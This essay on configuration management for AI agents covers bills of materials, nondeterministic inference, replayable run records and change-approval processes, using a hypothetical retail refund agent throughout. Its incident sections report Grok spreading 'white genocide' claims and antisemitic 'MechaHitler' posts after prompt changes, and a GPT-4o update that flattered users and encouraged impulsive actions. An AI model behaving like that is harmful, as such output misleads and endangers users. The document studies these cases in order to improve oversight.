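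CycloneDX, an OWASP format that the industry body Ecma International has adopted as a standard, has supported bills of materials for machine learning since version 1.5. The March 2026 guide, which uses version 1.7, treats a model as a component with its own package address. In its main example, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen-7B, the address combines the model's name on Hugging Face with a full commit hash. Where a repository offers several quantised copies of a model, the guide gives each file its own entry so that readers don't confuse 4-bit and 8-bit copies that share a name.

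A CycloneDX bill can also contain lineage. In a section called "formulation", the author lists the hardware, software libraries and data used in training, then describes the work task by task, with the inputs and outputs of each. A bill with a full formulation section covers both what is in the system and what its model came from, so the four kinds of record don't always correspond to four separate files.

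CycloneDX covers prompts more fully than SPDX's AI profile, but not fully enough for the refund agent. The guide recommends listing tokenizers and prompt templates as labelled components, but its example for Qwen-7B covers only the chat template and gives only the name of a common format, ChatML. The name would stay the same if someone edited the template, so the retailer would need to add a hash. It could list its system prompt as a component in the same way, but each company would have to decide for itself how to do so. Version 2.0 would add records of which tools an agent may call. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* scheduled it for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December.

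### The G7 list and the refund agent

A buyer needs to know which entries to expect in a bill of materials, as well as the format for writing them. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, issued a list of elements for AI systems. ANSSI, the French agency, announced it in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group intends these elements to supplement the general ones for software. CISA's July 2026 update of the general elements added a hash for every component and left AI-specific elements to the G7 document.

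The G7 list has seven clusters, with fifty elements in all:

- Metadata (10 elements) describes the bill itself, including its author, version, date and signature.
- System-level properties (9) include the system's components, version, intended use and flows of data.
- Models (13) covers each model's identity, hash, licence, training methods and the earlier models it came from.
- Datasets (10) covers the identity, origin, sensitivity and licence of the data used over a model's life.
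- Infrastructure (2) covers supporting software and links to a separate bill for the hardware.
- Security properties (4) covers safeguards, certifications, security policies and known vulnerabilities.
- Key performance indicators (2) covers security test results and operational measures such as uptime.

Applying the list to the refund agent gives mixed results.

| Part | Closest G7 element | Does the list cover it? |
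|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model identifier, version and hash value | Yes, but the retailer must enter the hash as unknown |
| Sampling settings | Model properties | Loosely; the examples include hyperparameters |
| Serving software | Infrastructure software | Yes, if the provider discloses it |
| System prompt | None | No |
| Tool descriptions | None | No |
| Tool code | Infrastructure software | Yes; the examples include tools |
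| Retrieval index | System components | Yes, as a database |
| Memory | System components | Only if the retailer counts the file as a database |
| Scaffolding | System components and infrastructure software | Yes, as ordinary software |

The word "prompt" appears in the document only in connection with controls against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Tools and scaffolding are covered because they are software, and the list includes external services and the protocols between agents as examples of data flow. But the plain-English instructions that direct the agent have no element of their own. If a manager added a line to the agent's instructions about being firm with late returns, the retailer could update all fifty elements of its bill and still have no element for the new wording.

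This gap probably reflects the list's origins in supply-chain security. A security team wants to know about components from elsewhere that have hidden flaws, whereas a company usually writes its own prompt. The working group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, because that would help people judge the damage from a compromised agent. It recognised that autonomy was important but decided against a separate element, noting that jurisdictions might deal with it differently, including through safety requirements.

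Friedman and Leiserson's more basic objection is that the G7 group's elements can hardly serve as a minimum, because the group describes them as "not mandatory". The list that an American agency published for ordinary software in 2021 did set a minimum, and buyers could refuse a bill that fell short of it. Some of the G7 elements, such as "security controls", are also so open-ended that two companies could fill them in honestly and produce entries that no program could compare. Friedman and Leiserson want a shorter list that companies can complete now, and they insist that a bill for an AI system must include the software that coordinates agents and connects them to tools. Their suggested fields for models and datasets don't include prompts either.

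They also accept that even a better list would not be a record of a run. They write that an AI system's bill of materials "cannot fully capture the state or behavior of that system" at a given moment. An agent may gain access to an outside service during a run, use it once and disconnect before anyone updates an inventory.

### How far to trust a bill's entries

A correctly formatted bill of materials can still have empty fields. Friedman and Leiserson observe that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets, so information tends to be missing for the most widely used models. They recommend keeping the empty fields and marking them as known unknowns, which lets a later reader tell a refusal to disclose from an oversight.

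Bills that people write by hand also contain mistakes. The sample training record in the CycloneDX guide lists the communications library NCCL as version 2.19.3 in one field and 2.29.2 in its reference label. This mismatch is harmless in a teaching example, but in a real bill it could cause a company searching for a vulnerable release to miss an affected product or raise a false alarm.

Generating bills automatically should prevent that sort of slip. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that produces bills in SPDX 3.0 format. It takes structured facts from MLflow, Kaggle and Hugging Face, and uses a language model to write descriptions from source code and documentation. If one source has no value for a field, the program tries the next. If a required field is still missing, the program logs it for a person to fill in later and continues.

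Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects, including one that classifies chest X-rays and another that predicts air quality. They rated 59 per cent of the 124 fields it generated "perfect" and 32 per cent "good", meaning they had minor omissions. About eleven had substantial gaps or factual errors. Settings and scores copied from MLflow were consistently perfect. The language model did worse, sometimes inventing details or losing track of long files, and it did poorly on fields such as a model's limitations when the project's files didn't contain the information.

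This is encouraging evidence for copying facts from a tracker, but it doesn't show how complete records are in ordinary projects. The structured information existed because Pepe and colleagues had added MLflow to the eight training scripts themselves. They also graded their own tool's output, on a small sample. They didn't test a system like the refund agent, whose important parts are mostly prompts, tools and a model accessed through someone else's interface.

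Different generators may also produce different bills for the same system. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which programs that generate ordinary software bills often gave different results for the same input because they used different rules to find dependencies. A retailer that changed generators between April and June might see components appear or disappear even though the agent had not changed. As a useful precaution, the G7 list includes the name and version of the program that produced the bill.

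An accurate bill of materials can become false if someone later alters it or the data it describes. Safronov and colleagues designed TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) to make such alterations detectable. A developer first signs a record for each training dataset, containing its hash, source, licence and time of access. Another record links the collection of datasets to the training code and the resulting weights, and a final one links the weights and their settings to the code that runs the model. Each record has its own signature, so an auditor can start with the deployed system, follow the hashes back to the data and spot any dataset that someone has replaced.

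These signatures have the same limits as those on model files, and Safronov and colleagues themselves warn that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean secure. The signatures also can't prove that the named data produced the weights. The classes Safronov and colleagues describe cover data, code, weights and settings, but not prompts or tool descriptions.

Safronov and colleagues' strongest argument is that SPDX and CycloneDX lack this chain of signed links. Other parts of their comparison are less convincing. They criticise SPDX for treating datasets as generic files, though version 3.0 has a dataset profile. They also find no explicit model of workflows in CycloneDX, though its 2026 guide describes training workflows in detail. A company already using either format would probably do better to add signatures to its existing bills of materials than to switch.

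Radanliev and colleagues tried to connect a bill of materials to individual results. They extended CycloneDX 1.5 for secure research environments, where scientists analyse confidential data such as medical records. Their program inspects the installed software before a job, monitors which libraries and models load while it runs, and then computes a hash of every table, plot or prediction. It binds those hashes to the bill, so a reader can check which recorded configuration produced a result. They reported 98.7 per cent "reproducibility fidelity" and a 63 per cent reduction in manual oversight in a simulated environment. The main test was a single workflow that predicted cancer outcomes with decision trees, which are far easier to record and rerun than a language model on a provider's machines.

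The technique itself would work for the refund agent. The loop program could hash the reply to the customer, sign a record containing that hash and the manifest's hash, and file the record with the conversation. If someone changed the record in June to attribute the April refusal to a different manifest, the signature would no longer be valid.

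## Reproducing a past output

A signed record can prove in June which manifest produced the refusal in April. An engineer may also want to reproduce the refusal by running that configuration again. Whether that is possible depends on how closely the new output must match the original.

The strictest aim is identical text, word for word. The second is the same distribution of outputs. One configuration can give many replies because the serving software picks each token (a word or part of a word) according to the model's probabilities. If the agent refused customers like this one in two conversations out of a hundred in April, a faithful copy should refuse them about as often in June. The third aim is the same decision, where the agent refuses the refund again but may word the refusal differently.

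A system can reproduce its overall score without reproducing the same text or even the same answers. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave the model Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed with the load on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, or about one in forty. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent, so someone who checked only the score would have noticed almost none of these changes. Decisions on borderline refunds might change more often, because each mathematics problem has a single right answer that this model usually finds.

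### Why the same request gives different text

Random choice between tokens is an obvious cause of variation between runs. An operator can remove it by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time. Xin and colleagues had done that, but the text still changed because of rounding.

Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, the second 4 is lost in the same way, and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result, and generating one token takes billions of additions.

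According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the graphics processor (GPU) programs that generate text, called kernels, generally add numbers in a fixed order. Repeating one large matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. The paper therefore rejects engineers' common explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's many cores work at once and may finish in an unpredictable order.

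The order changes because a server processes many customers' requests together in batches to save time, and its kernels divide up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would return the same replies, but a customer has no control over who else is using the service at that moment.

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but the model generates each token from the ones before it, so replies tend to keep diverging once they differ. In the refund agent, an early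 difference could lead to a different tool call.

The lab rewrote the kernels to add the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. An ordinary kernel might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 to keep four cores busy, and into fewer parts when the server has more requests. The lab's version fixes the size of each part at, say, 256, which always gives three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller model took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, compared with 26 seconds normally.

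### What operators can switch on

SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for serving models, both have a batch-invariant mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that SGLang's mode caused an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It remains off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes vLLM's mode as a beta, although the developers have tested it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

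SGLang can also repeat replies at temperatures above zero. It derives its "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, so the same request with the same seed gives the same reply. An operator can therefore keep the variety of sampling and still replay any conversation.

The slowdown may be much worse on a busy server than the early figures suggest. Xin and colleagues ran two models on four GPUs each, and the two programs' deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, though the worst results came from overloaded servers. Their own system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. Reaching that speed requires tuning for the expected traffic, and in one test settings tuned for short chats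 took four times as long on long documents. Even so, an operator that runs its own models can no longer assume that exact replay is too slow for everyday use.

The retailer with the refund agent can't switch on any of this, because the provider runs the serving software. Hosted services have moved away from supporting repeatable outputs. In November 2023, OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* introduced a seed that gave "(mostly) consistent outputs" and a "system fingerprint", a code that changed when OpenAI altered its servers in ways that could affect replies. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks both as deprecated. Anthropic rejects custom temperatures on its recent models and tells customers who set the temperature to zero to get repeatable text that this setting "never guaranteed identical outputs". A retailer using either company's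 models can aim for the same distribution of outputs or the same decision, but can't count on identical text.

### What a replayable run record contains

Xin and colleagues express a model's output as a formula:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s is the seed, and M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, meaning the build of the serving software, the type of GPU and how the model is divided among GPUs. T is the set of tuned values that Detent fixes, and B is the state of the batch. B is impractical to record, but batch-invariant serving removes its effect. The other variables have to be in the run record. An agent calls the model several times in one conversation, and each call has its own x.

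| Item | What to store for the kettle conversation | Can the retailer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The exact text sent to the model at each call, after any shortening | Yes, if it runs its own loop program |
| Tool results | The delivery date from the order lookup and the policy passages from the search | Yes |
| Random seed | The seed and the sampling settings | No, unless the provider accepts a seed and follows it |
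| Model snapshot | The version that produced each reply | The name only |
| Serving version | The software build and its settings, and the type and number of GPUs | No |

The record should include the hardware because batch invariance only prevents differences caused by changes in the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter replies significantly, especially from models that reason at length before answering.

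The loop program should save the assembled text as well as the version of each part. Otherwise an engineer would have to rebuild the context from the prompt, the index and the memory file, and any mistake would produce a different x. The program should also save tool results, because the same calls may return different results later. By June, the order lookup might show that the retailer has refunded the kettle, and a tool that returns today's date would put the purchase well outside the thirty-day limit. During a replay, the loop program should return the stored results without running the tools, because running them again could issue a real refund.

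Some of the model's output has to be saved even though the customer never sees it. Anthropic's recent models return reasoning blocks that by default contain a signature but no text. When the loop program sends back a tool result, it has to include those blocks unaltered, or Anthropic's servers reject the request. A log of only the visible messages therefore can't be used to restart the conversation halfway through.

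The model that replies may also differ from the one the retailer requested. Anthropic offers an optional setting that automatically runs a request on another model if the first declines it on safety grounds. OpenAI's replies name the model used and the class of service that handled the request, so the loop program should copy those values from the reply, not from its own settings.

If the provider also runs the loop program, the retailer may never see the full context. Since 2 October 2026, developers using OpenAI's Agents API have been able to retrieve the messages and tool calls for an individual turn. If OpenAI's software had condensed the conversation by that turn, the retrieved history might not match the text the model received.

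### Storage and privacy

Text takes up little space. If the refund agent makes five calls per conversation and sends 10,000 tokens each time, a full record takes about 200 kilobytes, at roughly four bytes per token. A million conversations would fit on an ordinary disk. Records of long-running agents can grow much larger, because the loop program resends the whole history at every call. If an agent made 200 calls averaging half a million tokens, saving every context in full would take 400 megabytes. Saving only the new text at each call, plus a note of every deletion, would reduce that to a few megabytes.

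Privacy is a harder problem, because a run record contains the customer's name, order and complaint, and perhaps her address. European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its stated purpose, and customers can often ask for erasure sooner. Removing the name and address from the stored text protects the customer but changes the prompt, so a replay would no longer be exact. It would usually be close enough to test the decision, because the customer's name shouldn't affect a refund.

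A retailer could keep full records for as long as customers normally take to complain, then delete the conversation and keep the manifest. After that, it could still identify the configuration and who approved it, but it couldn't replay the refusal.

### When the provider retires the model

Even a perfect record can't be replayed if the model is no longer available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and that requests to a retired model fail. If the retailer's provider had the same policy and gave notice on 10 April, the day after the refusal, the model could be gone by 9 June. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it on 30 November, fourteen months after the date in the snapshot's name. It lists only tentative retirement dates for its current models,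 none sooner than about a year after release.

The other large providers have similar policies. OpenAI emails affected customers, and its standard API stops accepting requests for a model once the model is shut down. One such email, which a user copied to the company's forum under the title *Deprecation notice*, listed dated snapshots that would close on 23 July 2026, including some from March 2025. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model a month before retirement and all access once the model is retired. Pinning a snapshot therefore protects the retailer from silent changes only until the snapshot is retired.

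Providers retire models because serving them is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models the company keeps available. Storing weights is much cheaper, and Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. At the time, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything at other AI labs.

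Anthropic's commitment means that a court or regulator investigating a serious accident years later could ask for a test on the original weights. Those weights alone would probably be enough to recover the distribution of outputs, but to recover the identical text, Anthropic would also need the old serving software and the same kind of hardware, which the commitment doesn't cover. The commitment also doesn't give customers a way to run a retired model, although Anthropic hopes to make past models available again eventually.

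An operator that runs downloadable weights can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of both the weights and the serving software.

### Whether traceability needs exact replay

Accident investigators can rarely repeat an accident. The missile engineers couldn't launch the same Atlas twice, so they worked from telemetry and configuration records. By that standard, the retailer needs only a good run record. If the record shows that the policy search returned a page with a fourteen-day limit, an engineer can identify the likely cause from the record.

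But missile engineers usually had a physical fault to look for, such as a leaking valve, and could test another valve of the same type. A sampled refusal may leave nothing comparable to examine. Suppose an agent refused a customer's refund even though the delivery date, policy passage and prompt in the run record were all correct. If an engineer reruns the conversation and the agent grants the refund, the refusal could have been a rare draw from a configuration that usually works, or something that mattered could be missing from the record.

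Rerunning the same request many times helps if the model is still available. If the configuration refuses the request one time in a hundred, 300 reruns have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one refusal. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, an engineer would need about 30,000 reruns for the same chance. Even then, getting no refusals in all those reruns wouldn't prove that the record was complete.

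A single exact replay can test whether the record of a run is complete. On a batch-invariant server, a complete and correct record must reproduce the same text, so any difference means that the record is wrong or missing something. Exact replay is less helpful for finding the cause of an output. If an engineer investigating a refusal deletes a note from the agent's memory and the refusal disappears, the note may have caused it, or the model may have been so close to complying that an unrelated change to the prompt would have had the same effect. To distinguish these, the engineer would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each refuses. That requires reproducing the original distribution of outputs, but not the identical text.

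The retailer can name the configuration, its approvers and their evidence without replaying anything, so the objection is right about traceability as the argument defines it. But rare failures are much harder to diagnose without replay, as the reply points out. For hosted models, recording more at the time can partly substitute for replay. OpenAI's chat interface can return the probability of each token in a reply along with up to twenty alternatives, though not every model supports this. If the retailer had stored those figures on 9 April, an engineer could see in June whether the refusal had been nearly certain or a close call, even if the provider had retired the model by then.

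## Change boards and the approval of changes

Replaying a refusal can help an engineer find out why the agent refused, but it can't show whether anyone approved the change that caused it. Suppose `refund-prompt-14`, which went live on 3 April, adds one line to the previous version: "Be firm with customers about late returns." Under the second premise, someone with the authority to approve that line must have approved it, and a record must show the approval.

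### From request to record

The Air Force still uses a longer form of the procedure it developed for missiles. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Standard Process For Configuration Change Management (CCM)* (2024) is mandatory for all the centre's programmes and sets a time for each step.

1. **Request.** A contractor, a military command or the programme office describes the change and the reason for it. Staff make a first judgement of whether it is major or minor, and decide within about three days whether it deserves a full proposal.
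2. **Proposal.** The requester has 30 days to write one.
3. **Impact analysis.** Specialists spend seven days assessing the effect on cybersecurity and seven on airworthiness. Staff then confirm the classification, and people from engineering, logistics, training, finance, testing and other departments have 20 days to comment.
4. **Decision.** The board has another 20 days. Its members advise, but the chair, normally the programme manager, decides whether to approve, reject or defer the change, and signs a directive.
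5. **Implementation.** Contractors or military staff make the change while a named monitor follows their progress.
6. **Verification and record.** The monitor signs evidence that the change went in. The configuration manager then has 30 days to update the documents and close the file.

These times add up to about four months, not counting the work itself. The centre's target is 90 days or less from receiving a formal proposal to the chair's signature. The US Department of Defense's *Configuration Control* (1988) set out nearly the same steps, from a proposal through review and approval to a check that the change had been made.

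A major change affects how an item functions or performs, or whether it is interchangeable with the old one. A minor change has little or no effect on any of these. In practice almost every change is major. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring of EIA-649-1* (2015) classifies a change as major if it affects an approved baseline, a connecting product, operating instructions, user training or cost, or if it corrects a deficiency. It counts only "administrative or documentation clarifications and corrections" as minor.

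That remaining category doesn't work well for prompts. Correcting a sentence in a missile's paperwork doesn't change the missile, but correcting one in a system prompt changes the system itself. Under the 2015 criteria, even fixing a spelling mistake in the refund prompt would be a major change, because the prompt is part of the baseline. The law may also require new approval for some changes, however the company classifies them.

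### One line through the process

The manager wants the new line because too many customers are getting refunds after the deadline. The request should give that reason, since reviewers can't judge the edit without knowing what it is for. The edit is a major change because it is meant to alter refund decisions, which cost money.

The impact analysis should quickly show that the line doesn't define "late". The policy allows thirty days from delivery, but the model might treat a kettle delivered twenty days ago as a late return. The people who maintain the policy pages can check the wording against the policy, and customer-service staff can estimate how many more complaints to expect. An engineer can run the old and new prompts on 500 stored requests that the policy allows, keeping the other eight parts fixed. If the old prompt leads to 5 refusals and the new one to 20, the chair has good reason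 to reject the line, even though it sounds sensible.

The manager might then propose "Refuse refunds requested more than thirty days after delivery", and the engineer would test it in the same way. After the chair approves it, an employee moves the production label to the new version, and a colleague checks that the text the loop program sends has the approved hash. The record should contain that hash, the manager's reason, the test results, the approver's name and the date.

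A small retailer could do all this in an afternoon with a three-person board. Most of the benefit would come from the impact analysis, as in Johnson's power supply example.

### Emergencies and temporary departures

Some changes can't wait even that long. If the agent starts refusing every customer, the employee on duty should be able to restore the last approved baseline at once and have the board review the decision the next day. The retailer should grant this authority in advance and restrict it to specific actions, such as restoring a baseline or switching off the refund tool. Otherwise people in a hurry will be tempted to call their changes emergencies.

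An operator may also need to temporarily run something that doesn't match the baseline. The Air Force handles this with a variance, a written permission to depart from a requirement for a set period or number of units. The baseline stays the same, and the variance records that someone knowingly accepted an item that doesn't comply. The Air Force also allows temporary modifications for urgent missions or testing, and requires evidence that they were later removed.

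The retailer would need a variance if its provider redirected the approved model's name to a newer model, as Google has done with some of its model names. The old model might no longer be available, and switching off the agent would leave customers waiting. A manager could instead allow the agent to run on the new model for fourteen days while engineers test that model. On the fifteenth day, someone would have to approve a new baseline, extend the variance or switch the agent off. The variance needs an expiry date because people easily forget temporary arrangements that seem to be working.

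### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already had a review process for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, when someone bypassed it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, that person edited the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, people who asked about a baseball player's salary or HBO's changes of name got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa.

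xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. Only the extra checks address the cause. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad change after someone has made it.

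xAI gave the time of the edit but, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) pointed out, didn't disclose who was responsible. Nor did it explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access to the prompt, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. This was also the second such incident in three months. In February, a prompt change had led Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made that change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

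A review rule is only reliable if unreviewed edits can't reach customers. For this reason, the Air Force backs its procedure with access controls and audits. A software company can configure its deployment program to accept a prompt only from a controlled repository and only after a second person has approved it. It can also block everyone from editing the live copy directly.

By July xAI was publishing its prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that early that month the company added instructions for Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The software developer Simon Willison guessed that the published instructions had caused this behavior.

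xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI had updated a piece of code that supplied Grok's instructions, and the update had brought in a set of obsolete ones. It ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engineers then tested the bot with parts of its instructions removed to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another directed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

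Willison (2025) reported that the first of those lines was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went live. Someone who had checked every published edit would have missed a line that xAI itself blamed. A review rule limited to prompt edits might not have covered the line either, because the instructions arrived through a code update.

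The prompt may not be the whole explanation. Willison also quoted another developer, Ian Bicking, who doubted the prompt was to blame because small prompt edits don't push other companies' models into such behaviour. In a similar case in April, tests showed that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, but xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that the company might be influencing Grok in other ways, such as further training, which changes the weights and can't be seen in a published prompt.

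Most large developers did not publish even that much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI and Anthropic with publishing prompts, but found that OpenAI, Google and Meta did not do so for their frontier systems. Anthropic's published prompts left out the tool descriptions. xAI still listed its prompt repository as public in 2026, although in April of that year Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products.

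### An approved update that OpenAI had to withdraw

OpenAI released a bad version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025 without anyone bypassing review. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They included fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

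Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding and personality, which generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them, which OpenAI had no pre-launch test for. OpenAI decided that the users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' unease.

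The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick way to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Judging by OpenAI's account, this update met the second premise. The company knew what had changed, had approved it, and could restore a previous version within a day. But it had approved the change on poor evidence. The A/B test was particularly misleading because people who enjoy flattery tend to rate it highly.

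OpenAI could give only an "early assessment" of what had gone wrong in training. It thought the changes had together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Releasing the changes one at a time would have made the cause easier to find, though the combination might still have caused trouble once the last one went in.

Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process. OpenAI hadn't announced this update properly because it expected the effect to be small. In the Air Force's terms, it had treated a major change as a minor one. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised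 to announce even subtle updates.

The new rule gives testers more influence, but someone still has to judge how much unease should stop a release, because OpenAI would release very little if one tester's vague discomfort were always enough.

### The survey evidence against boards

DORA, the DevOps Research and Assessment programme, has surveyed software teams for years about how they work and how well they deliver. Its findings suggest that responding to failures like these with more formal approval usually makes things worse.

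In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed surveys from 2014 to 2017. Their main result, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, was that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. Their change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a problem in service, was no better.

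DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that the 2019 survey also found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. The survey supported the explanation that such review might even increase failures, because slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found similar reasons to doubt change boards when it examined technology changes at financial firms in 2019. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none. Yet 3.8 per cent of major changes caused incidents, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

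However, a high approval rate is weak evidence that a board is useless. People may correct their proposals before the meeting because they know the board will examine them. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* also reports the FCA's suggestion that boards may act more like "flight control". A board that keeps two risky changes from going in on the same night is useful even if it approves both.

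DORA's surveys are correlational, so they can't show what would happen if a particular company abolished its board. Suppose half of all companies have a change fail rate of 20 per cent and the rest have 10 per cent. The worse half then set up boards, which cut their rate to 10 per cent. A survey would find no difference between companies with and without boards, even though the boards had halved failures at the companies that set them up. Companies do sometimes create boards after a run of failed releases.

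The link between change boards and slow delivery is easier to accept as causal, because waiting for a meeting takes time. But the change fail rate counts a brief outage the same as a disaster, so a board that prevented one catastrophe in every thousand changes would barely affect the rate.

Other evidence supports some kinds of formal control. The FCA found that firms with longer-established governance had more successful changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a strong correlation between effective change management and system availability, but no correlation between sending every change to a board and either better availability or fewer failed changes. These findings are also correlational. Overall, the evidence is against sending every change to a board, but much less of it bears on using a board only for a few dangerous changes.

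### Approval without a meeting

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change as part of normal development, backed by automated tests and monitoring. Many regulations require someone other than the author to approve a change, and a colleague's recorded approval can satisfy this requirement. Teams should identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely. The change board can then concentrate on coordination between teams and on decisions that carry serious business risk.

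Routine changes may not need individual decisions. Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021) reports a suggestion from the FCA's review that firms automate the approval of small operational changes. Someone with authority approves a type of change once, along with the checks it must pass, and a program then approves each change of that type that passes them.

The refund agent's changes might be divided like this.

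| Change | Who approves it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a policy page that the policy team has signed off | Standing approval | A program confirms that the page is the current version |
| Correcting the order-lookup code | A colleague of the author | Automated software tests |
| Editing the system prompt or a tool description | A colleague, or the board if refund decisions change | Stored requests, run with the old and new text |
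| Moving to a new model, adding a tool or raising the refund limit | The board | A full set of tests, then a trial with a few customers |
| Restoring the last approved baseline in an emergency | The employee on duty, under standing approval | Review by the board the next day |

The table sorts changes by what they could do, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its risk. Software teams prefer small changes partly because reviewers can understand them, but reading a small prompt edit may not reveal its effect. Small edits still help after release, because an engineer who finds a problem has less to investigate.

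Automated tests can also give a false sense of safety. OpenAI's tests found nothing seriously wrong with the April update because none of them measured sycophancy. Likewise, the retailer's stored requests wouldn't reveal how a change affects a kind of customer who doesn't appear in them. Someone should therefore spend time talking to the updated agent before a significant change goes live, and should be able to refer the change to the board if something seems wrong.

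### More changes than people can read

A colleague's approval means little if the colleague has no time to read the change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review before they are merged) from January 2024 to April 2026.

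The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored, and their total number had risen to 3.1 times the early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
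| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

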